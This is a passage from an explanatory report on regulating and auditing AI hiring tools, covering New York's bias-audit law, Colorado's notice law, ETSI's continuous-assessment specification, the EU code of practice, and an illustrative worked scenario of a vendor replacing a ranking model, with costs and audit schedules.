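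Only the date triggers these duties, so a vendor could replace its model the day after an audit and the employer might not test the new one for a year. The bias audit also uses a narrow measure. It would find no change if the ranking tool's failure rate tripled equally in every group, because each group would still fill the same share of the shortlist.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators looked at 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them and notices from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement, for example because the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell an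 employer that ignored the law from one that has no covered tool, a problem the paper calls "null compliance".

Employers' freedom to decide whether Local Law 144 covers their tools may also explain why nearly all the published audits looked good. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination cases, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most-selected group's rate, and almost every audit reported figures above that. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer could legally publish bad figures. But publishing them might invite a discrimination lawsuit, and an employer can avoid publishing by deciding its tool isn't covered.

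Audits were still rare a year later. Gerchick (2025) collected every public audit report that could be found by early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a public report.

The city's own enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, covering July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the agency, so complaints lost this way couldn't trigger any action. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, add that the agency received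 very few complaints and hadn't checked whether its intake system worked.

The agency accepted most of the recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more staff and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Even strong enforcement would not change the annual schedule or who is covered.

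### Colorado replaces assessment with notice

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required impact assessments and broad risk management, but businesses criticized it, as Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology* recounts, and the state never implemented it. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement. The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists duties to document, notify, keep records and offer human review from 1 January 2027, but no duty to reassess a system after a modification.

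Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires developers to notify deployers of "material updates" within a reasonable time. These are updates that the developer knows, or should know, are likely to materially affect the outputs or performance relevant to the tool's intended use. Routine maintenance and cosmetic changes don't count. Developers and deployers must keep compliance records for three years, and developers' records must include version identifiers and change logs.

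These records would help an auditor trace a change, but the law doesn't require anyone to carry out the audit. It may also not cover some suppliers, because a company that makes a component counts as a developer only if it designs, markets or intends the component for use in such decisions. The vendor of a general-purpose language model could argue that it does none of these. The software company would then have to discover an unannounced model change itself before it could notify the employer.

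The attorney general was still working on the detailed rules in late October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that companies needed at least 12 months after the final version. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, also requires notice instead of bias audits. However, Cunningham and Witt say courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. That gives employers some reason to test voluntarily.

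### A replaced model, from alarm to decision

The ranking tool has been in use for nine months when the vendor replaces the model without giving the 60 days' notice its contract requires. The figures are illustrative.

| Date in 2028 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 4 October | The vendor replaces the model and keeps the old name |
| Thursday 5 October | The border prompts set off an alarm, and the company runs all 3,000 saved applications |
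| Friday 6 October | The employer limits the tool; the company copies the evidence and stops other changes |
| 9 to 20 October | The company looks for the cause and rewrites the prompt |
| 23 to 27 October | The first corrected version fails its test |
| 30 October to 3 November | The company corrects the prompt again |
| 6 to 17 November | The second version passes |
| Monday 20 November | The head of recruitment renews approval |

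On Thursday the tool misses 60 of the 2,000 randomly chosen saved applications, or 3%, compared with 20 before launch. If its true miss rate were at the 2% limit, it would miss that many or more only about 0.2% of the time. The tool also misses 30 of the 1,000 applications from the group that makes up 5% of applicants. The breach is clear enough that the company doesn't pay to measure it more precisely, and saves the recruiters' time for testing the correction.

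The first fallback in the design record is the last assessed version, but the vendor has switched off the old model, so the head of recruitment has to choose another fallback. The auditor finds that 45 of the 60 missed applicants rank in the 20% of all applications just below the cut-off, and the pattern is similar in the group. If recruiters read those applications and recognise 40 of the 45, the failure rate returns to 1%.

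| Option, from 6 October to 19 November | Cost of recruiters' time | Extra failures compared with the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the tool running as it is | None | About 1,180 |
| Recruiters also read the fifth below the cut-off | About €17,800 | About none |
| Recruiters read everything | About €88,800 | None |

The middle option costs about €15 per failure prevented. It takes the equivalent of two or three full-time recruiters, whereas reading every application takes 12 or 13, more than the employer has. For another €800, recruiters also read the same fifth of the applications that the new model ranked on Wednesday and Thursday.

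The law could still require the more expensive choice. If the change to the new model is a substantial modification under the AI Act, the employer is using a version that has no conformity assessment. A cautious employer might postpone its less urgent vacancies and have recruiters read the applications for the rest.

The cause is fairly specific. Of the 60 people missed, 42 would have made the shortlist under the old model, and 30 of those 42 describe their work by project instead of by employer. The company adds an instruction about such applications. It also checks the requirements that depend on the model, including those on preference for AI-written text and the meaning of a given score, but leaves out the complaints procedure and the log retention period, which do not.

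The first corrected version has 31 failures in 2,000 September applications. The halving rule allows 27, so this version fails and nobody pays to test the group. The second version is tested on new samples with a limit of 26. It has 22 failures in 2,000 random applications and 24 in 2,000 from the group, so it passes both tests. The judgements cost €6,000 for the first version and €12,000 for the second.

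The auditor grades the 3% failure rate as a breach that the company has now corrected. The missing notice and the unavailable fallback are weaknesses, because the same thing could happen next month. Before approval, the company repeats the internal assessment and signs a new declaration. The head of recruitment adds the condition that recruiters go back to reading applications below the cut-off if the weekly recheck finds ten failures in its first 400 cases.

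The whole episode costs about €36,600, not counting the developers' time. Half of that went on extra reading, which the company could have avoided if it had received the promised notice and tested the new model while the old one was still running.

### Signs of an audit in name only

The audit's scope is a good place to start looking for problems. After a model swap, an audit that examines only the software company's own prompts has left out the new model. Test results dated after the decision are another warning sign, as they are in a paper-only conformity assessment.

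An auditor can check the vendor's bills to see whether the company ran more tests than it put on file. Findings without an owner or a deadline tend to recur, so the same weakness in three successive reports suggests that nobody was required to correct it. It also helps to ask whether any audit has ever led the employer to limit the tool, and who had the authority to require that.

A second review of the same evidence is a stronger check than any of these signs. The New York agency's review of 32 companies might have seemed reassuring until the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same files. An employer can run a small version of this check by giving 50 of the audited applications to two recruiters who took no part in the audit and comparing their judgements with those in the report.

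## Scheduling design review, conformity assessment and audits together

The October 2028 audit found two weaknesses that rewriting a prompt could not fix: the vendor had not given notice, and the fallback was unavailable. Both problems go back to the design review. The software company could, for example, assess a second vendor's model in advance and keep it ready as a fallback.

### How each check supplies the next

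Each check uses records from an earlier one. The design review sets the 2% limit and decides what the tool logs. The conformity assessment measures the finished tool against the limit and records its configuration and 1% failure rate as the baseline. The change plan lists what the company may vary, such as the quarterly retraining. Monitoring compares the tool in use with the baseline, and if they differ, an audit determines why. The company then updates the design record with the findings.

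| If this is missing | What happens to the ranking tool |
|---|---|
| Design review | The company picks a limit after seeing the results, and the logs can't explain a ranking |
| Conformity assessment | The recheck finds a failure rate of 1.8%, and nobody knows whether it has risen |
| Change plan | Every retraining needs a new assessment, or someone calls it minor |
| Monitoring | A harmful change waits for the next scheduled audit |
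| Audit | Alarms go off, but nobody finds the cause or decides whether to keep using the tool |
| Return to the design | The vendor replaces the model again, and the fallback fails again |

A missing baseline is especially hard to replace, because the employer can't measure the failure rate of last year's version once the vendor has switched off the model behind it.

### Dates, triggers or both

Suppose a harmful change is equally likely on any day of the year. If an auditor comes once a year and finds every harmful change, each one goes unexamined for six months on average. If triggers catch 70% of harmful changes immediately, only the other 30% wait for the auditor, and the average across all harmful changes falls to 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 months. In general, if triggers immediately catch a share *c* of harmful changes and audits take place every *T* months, the average is (1 − *c*) × *T*/2 months.

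If each change raises the failure rate from 1% to 1.5%, 200 more qualified people a month miss the shortlist. A six-month delay then affects 1,200 people, and a 1.8-month delay affects 360.

| Arrangement | Average time unexamined | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit only | 6 months | 12 months |
| Triggers only | None for 70% of changes | No limit for the other 30% |
| Both | 1.8 months | 12 months |
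| Automated assessment every week | Half a week for changes the metrics detect | No limit for the rest |

Triggers miss the last 30% of changes, which nobody thought to watch for, such as recruiters gradually stopping their searches below the cut-off. Automated assessment also misses these changes, because it measures only what someone has written a metric for, so it works best as an addition to a yearly audit by people. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends an assessment at least once a year and after significant changes, by people independent of the teams that build and run the system.

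The model overstates how well the yearly audit works because it assumes that the audit finds every harmful change. If each audit finds only 80% of the harmful changes still in place, the average time a harmful change stays in place rises to nine months without triggers and 2.7 months with them.

The 70% is also an assumption, and it is less reliable if the triggers depend on the provider's own declarations. If the provider reports only half the changes it should, the share caught falls to 35% and the average delay rises to 3.9 months. The unreported changes may also be the more harmful ones. Suppose one of ten harmful changes causes half of all the harm, and the other nine share the rest equally. If triggers catch the worst change and six others, the average delay weighted by harm is one month. If the provider doesn't report the worst one, the unweighted average rises only from 1.8 to 2.4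 months, but the weighted average rises to four. Some triggers, such as the employer's weekly recheck, should therefore work without the provider's help.

False alarms also cost money. Ten a year would cost €120,000 if each led to a €12,000 test of 4,000 applications, but €3,900 if a recruiter first did a €390 check of 260 recent applications. However, a check of that size misses about one in five real rises to 3%. If it dismissed a fifth of all real alarms, the share caught would fall to 56% and the average delay would rise to 2.6 months. A cautious employer could repeat the quick check a week later before closing the case.

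### ETSI's specification for continuous assessment

Traditional audits usually take place every six to twelve months and leave long periods of risk in between, according to *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* by Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute that works on the method. In January 2026, ETSI, one of the three standards organisations that the EU officially recognises, published a specification for closing those gaps, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008). It is not a harmonised standard, and the AI Act doesn't require anyone to use it. In its announcement, ETSI (2026) presents the method as support for the Act's duty to monitor systems after they go on the market.

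The process has six stages:

1. *Scoping (A0).* The organisation collects the requirements that apply to the system. Where they conflict, law outranks harmonised standards, which outrank industry practice and internal policy.
2. *Operationalisation (A1).* It sorts the requirements into qualities such as accuracy and robustness, lists the risks to each, and derives metrics, thresholds and measurements. The result is a file that people can read and that also configures the automated tests. Stakeholders approve it at the start and again after any significant change to the system, its data or the requirements.
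3. *Evidence gathering (A2).* Software collects logs, model parameters, data samples and test results.
4. *Analysis (A3).* Software compares the measurements with the thresholds and records any deviation.
5. *Reporting (A4).* A report updates the system's status (compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant) and links it to the evidence.
6. *Follow-up (A5).* Someone corrects the fault, and the next round of measurements shows whether the correction worked.

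The first two stages resemble a design review, and the other four mix monitoring and audit. A cycle can start on a set date or after an event such as drift, a drop in performance or a security anomaly. The tests also run whenever someone deploys a new model.

ETSI defines three roles. The *auditee*, usually the provider, sets the scope, writes the metrics and runs the tests. The *auditing party* judges the results. The third role issues the statement of conformity. In a self-assessment, the provider fills all three roles. In a third-party assessment, an outside body receives the report and evidence, possibly through a direct data connection, and reaches its own conclusion. An accredited certification body can use the results of either kind of assessment to issue, renew or revoke a certificate. ETSI suggests that the certification body could do much of this automatically, and calls the result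 a "living certificate".

The specification also lets one assessment draw on another. The software company's tests could query the model vendor's current status, and the employer's tests could query the software company's. This would help the software company learn of a fault at the vendor, but a model that meets the vendor's own metrics may still rank job applications badly.

### The support assistant and its 0.5% limit

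ETSI illustrates the method with an invented company whose AI assistant summarises customers' support tickets and drafts replies. The main risk is that names, email addresses or phone numbers leak into its output or logs. The company chooses these rules:

| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Requirement | No readable personal data in answers or logs |
| Metric | Share of outputs and log entries in which a scan detects personal data |
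| Limit | 0.5% |
| Method | A language-processing model looks for names; pattern matching looks for emails and phone numbers |
| Frequency | Weekly and at every deployment |
| Evidence kept for | 180 days |
| Result for July 2025 | 0.3%, "conformant" |

The requirement allows no leaks, but the metric allows one in every 200 records. ETSI explains that zero is often impractical because the scanner raises false alarms, and that the engineering team accepted the remaining risk. That may be reasonable, but the people who build the assistant have loosened a requirement that the compliance department wrote.

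The result of 0.3% is also hard to interpret. If the scanner finds only half of the leaks and raises no false alarms, the true rate is 0.6%, which is over the limit. The metric also combines outputs and log entries. With 10,000 outputs and 90,000 log entries, a rate of 0.3% means 300 leaks. If all of them are in the outputs, 3% of outputs contain personal data. ETSI's own rules require a company to consider how uncertain its measurements are, including errors by any AI in the testing tool, but the example doesn't estimate this uncertainty.

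ETSI's other example is a program that forecasts demand for an online shop. Its Population Stability Index, which measures changes in the input data, reaches 0.27 against a limit of 0.20. The report lists the program as temporarily non-compliant, with retraining planned within eight days. Studies of drift alarms have found that changed inputs don't always make a model worse. The shop learns its actual sales within a week, so it could first check whether the forecasts had become less accurate.

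### Who checks the metrics?

Automation applies the same test every time and collects evidence before anyone has a reason to make it look better. It can also make tests easy to repeat. However, ETSI's specification contains no results from a real system, so the case for automation still rests on this kind of reasoning.

Software can't check whether a metric measures the right thing or detect a hazard that nobody listed. ETSI's sample report for the support assistant labels the system "TicketClassifier", and a human auditor would probably ask whether the tests had run on the right product.

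The specification also leaves a risk out of the assessment once the provider has accepted it. If the software company accepted the risk that its tool favours AI-written résumés, no metric would cover that risk and the status would stay "compliant". The report should therefore list the accepted risks next to the status and name the person who accepted each one.

ETSI counts reliance on objective measurements as one safeguard of an auditor's independence. But in a self-assessment, the provider chooses what to measure, sets the limit, runs the test and announces the result. An outside assessor is supposed to verify or accept the scope and metrics "where applicable", so the assessor may be able to skip this step. For automated certificates, ETSI makes the provider liable for the evidence and the certification body liable for applying the decision rules correctly, but it is less clear who is responsible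 for a bad metric.

The employer should approve the ranking tool's metrics before the company uses them, and the yearly auditor should test them. The auditor can put 20 known failures through the system to see how many the tests find, then compare the reported failure rate with the rate in a secret sample of live applications. If the sample's rate is clearly higher, the company has to replace the metric.

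### How the EU code of practice keeps reports up to date

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI combines dates and triggers for a different kind of document, a report on a model's risks. The code's safety chapter, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. Companies that sign the code give the EU's AI Office a report on each of these models before release. It explains why the risks are acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

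The company has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. Examples include further training, access to new tools, a change in how people use the model, and a serious incident involving a similar model. Better testing methods can also be a reason, even if the model hasn't changed. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the changed model. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time". The AI Office gets access within five business days of a confirmed update, though a company acting in good faith can send an interim report and take up to 15 business days to send the full one.

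For its most capable models, the company must also update the report at least every six months. In the simple model, a six-month interval with triggers that catch 70% of changes gives an average delay of 0.9 months. But the company may skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools haven't changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if it counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. The first exception weakens the fixed date as a way to catch changes that nobody has noticed, because a company that has noticed nothing will think the exception applies.

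The company reviews its overall safety framework every 12 months, or earlier if it has reason to doubt the framework. It also runs lighter tests at points it sets in advance, such as after a given amount of training.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers' reports are of limited use to the software company, since they concern large-scale risks and go to the AI Office. But a vendor that has to assess a major change before releasing it knows the change is coming, so it would have trouble arguing that it can't give its customers notice.

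### Who decides and who pays

Engineers understand their own changes best, which is a reason to let them decide whether a change needs an audit. But an audit could delay their work, so they also have a reason to decide against one. New York's audit law has the same weakness, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tools.

The EU code separates the roles inside a company. A board committee oversees risk management, and the executives who run research or products own the risks. Another executive, who must not run those activities, supports and monitors the work. Internal or outside auditors report to the board on whether the risk management is adequate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this division of responsibilities as the part of the commitment that most needs clarifying. The code also requires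 the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. For the ranking tool, the engineers can describe a change, but someone who doesn't manage releases should compare it with the written triggers. The employer should be able to overrule a decision not to audit.

There are arguments for and against each possible payer:

- *The provider* profits from the tool and can spread the cost over its customers. The drawback is the assessor's conflict of interest, though as Jacobs and colleagues explain, a public accreditation body checks and monitors assessors.
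- *The deployer* wants a tool that works, but it also wants a clean report, which may help to explain New York's favourable audits.
- *The public* has no product to sell, but public bodies have limited budgets. When a member state consults the AI Act's panel of scientific experts, for instance, it may have to pay their fees, as the European Union's 2026 amendment explains.

A workable compromise is to let one party pay for the assessment and another choose who carries it out, as the AI Act does for certain systems. The software company could similarly pay a fixed fee to an auditor whom the employer chooses.

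### Too few assessors, and small companies

The appointment of official assessors is behind schedule. European Commission consultations found delays in designating both national authorities and assessment bodies. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are late in appointing the authorities that approve assessors of AI medical devices. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet Yicai, cites a European Parliament briefing that only eight member states had named a single contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025. The figure covers regulators rather than assessors, but the same governments have to set up both.

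Security assessments may take up some of the same experts' time. The Cyber Resilience Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Notification of conformity assessment bodies*, requires member states to strive to have enough notified bodies by 11 December 2026 to avoid bottlenecks.

The 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets assessors apply once for designation under several laws, where the product law allows a single application. It also lets bodies already approved under certain product laws assess AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026, under certain conditions. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the requirements for such products apply, so it mainly helps manufacturers that want an early assessment.

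Hiring tools don't need a notified body, but triggered audits could still create a shortage of auditors. Suppose an audit takes a team three weeks, so each team can do about 15 a year. If 200 hiring tools use the same model and the vendor replaces it, all 200 need an audit at once. Finishing within a month would take about 160 teams. The vendor could ease the shortage by keeping the old model available for several months, so customers can switch at different times.

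Small companies have a good case for relief, because much of the cost is fixed. The yearly audit in the calendar below costs €21,000, which is about 4 cents per application for an employer that receives 480,000 applications a year and €1.75 for one that receives 12,000. ETSI's method also assumes that a company already has monitoring infrastructure and staff who can turn legal requirements into metrics. The legislators behind the 2026 amendment accepted that compliance had become more burdensome than expected, and extended a simplified quality management system, previously reserved for the very smallest firms, to all small and medium-sized ones. The EU code also lets smaller companies submit less detailed reports.

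The argument against relief for small companies is that a qualified applicant loses as much when a small company's tool fails as when a large company's does. It makes sense to shorten a small company's paperwork but keep its tests. An employer with 12,000 applications a year receives about 600 from a group that makes up 5% of applicants, which is too few for the 1,000-case test. The software company could combine cases from several small employers, provided they use the same configuration for similar jobs.

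### A year for the ranking tool

This calendar covers 2029, the tool's second year in use. All hours and costs are assumptions. Recruiters cost €30 an hour and other staff €60, and the auditor charges €1,000 a day for 15 days.

| When | Event | Who is responsible | Assumed hours or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Design review takes up the 2028 findings and approves the metrics | Software company and employer | 40 hours, €2,400 |
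| Every week | Recheck of 100 random cases and 100 from the group that makes up 5% of applicants | Employer's recruiters | 520 hours a year, €15,600 |
| Every day and week | Automated tests of the model, the saved applications and the tool's memory | Software company | 52 hours a year, €3,120, plus about $390 for the model |
| February, May, August, November | Retraining, with a test on 4,000 new applications and a comparison with the launch version | Software company; employer keeps the test judgements | €12,000 each time, €48,000 in all |
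| June | Trial of the fallback, in which recruiters read 400 applications without the tool | Both | 28 hours, €1,080 |
| September | Yearly audit, with a secret sample of 1,000 applications and another 1,000 from the group | Auditor chosen by the employer and paid by the company | €21,000 |
| October | Decision on the findings; changes to the design record | Head of recruitment | 16 hours, €960 |
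| After an alarm | Quick check of 260 applications, six times a year | Employer's recruiters | €390 each time, €2,340 in all |
| After a confirmed trigger | Audit of the affected requirements | Auditor, company and employer | €36,600 in reserve, the cost of the 2028 episode |

Without the reserve, the year costs about €95,000, or 20 cents per application. Retraining accounts for half of that. The company could save €24,000 by retraining only twice a year, which is more than the whole weekly recheck costs.

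A triggered audit in June wouldn't replace the September audit, because it would cover only the requirements the trigger affected. In September, the company makes no changes and stops the memory from updating, so that the auditor's whole sample comes from one configuration. If the vendor replaces the model that month, the auditor splits the sample at the replacement date and draws more cases in October.
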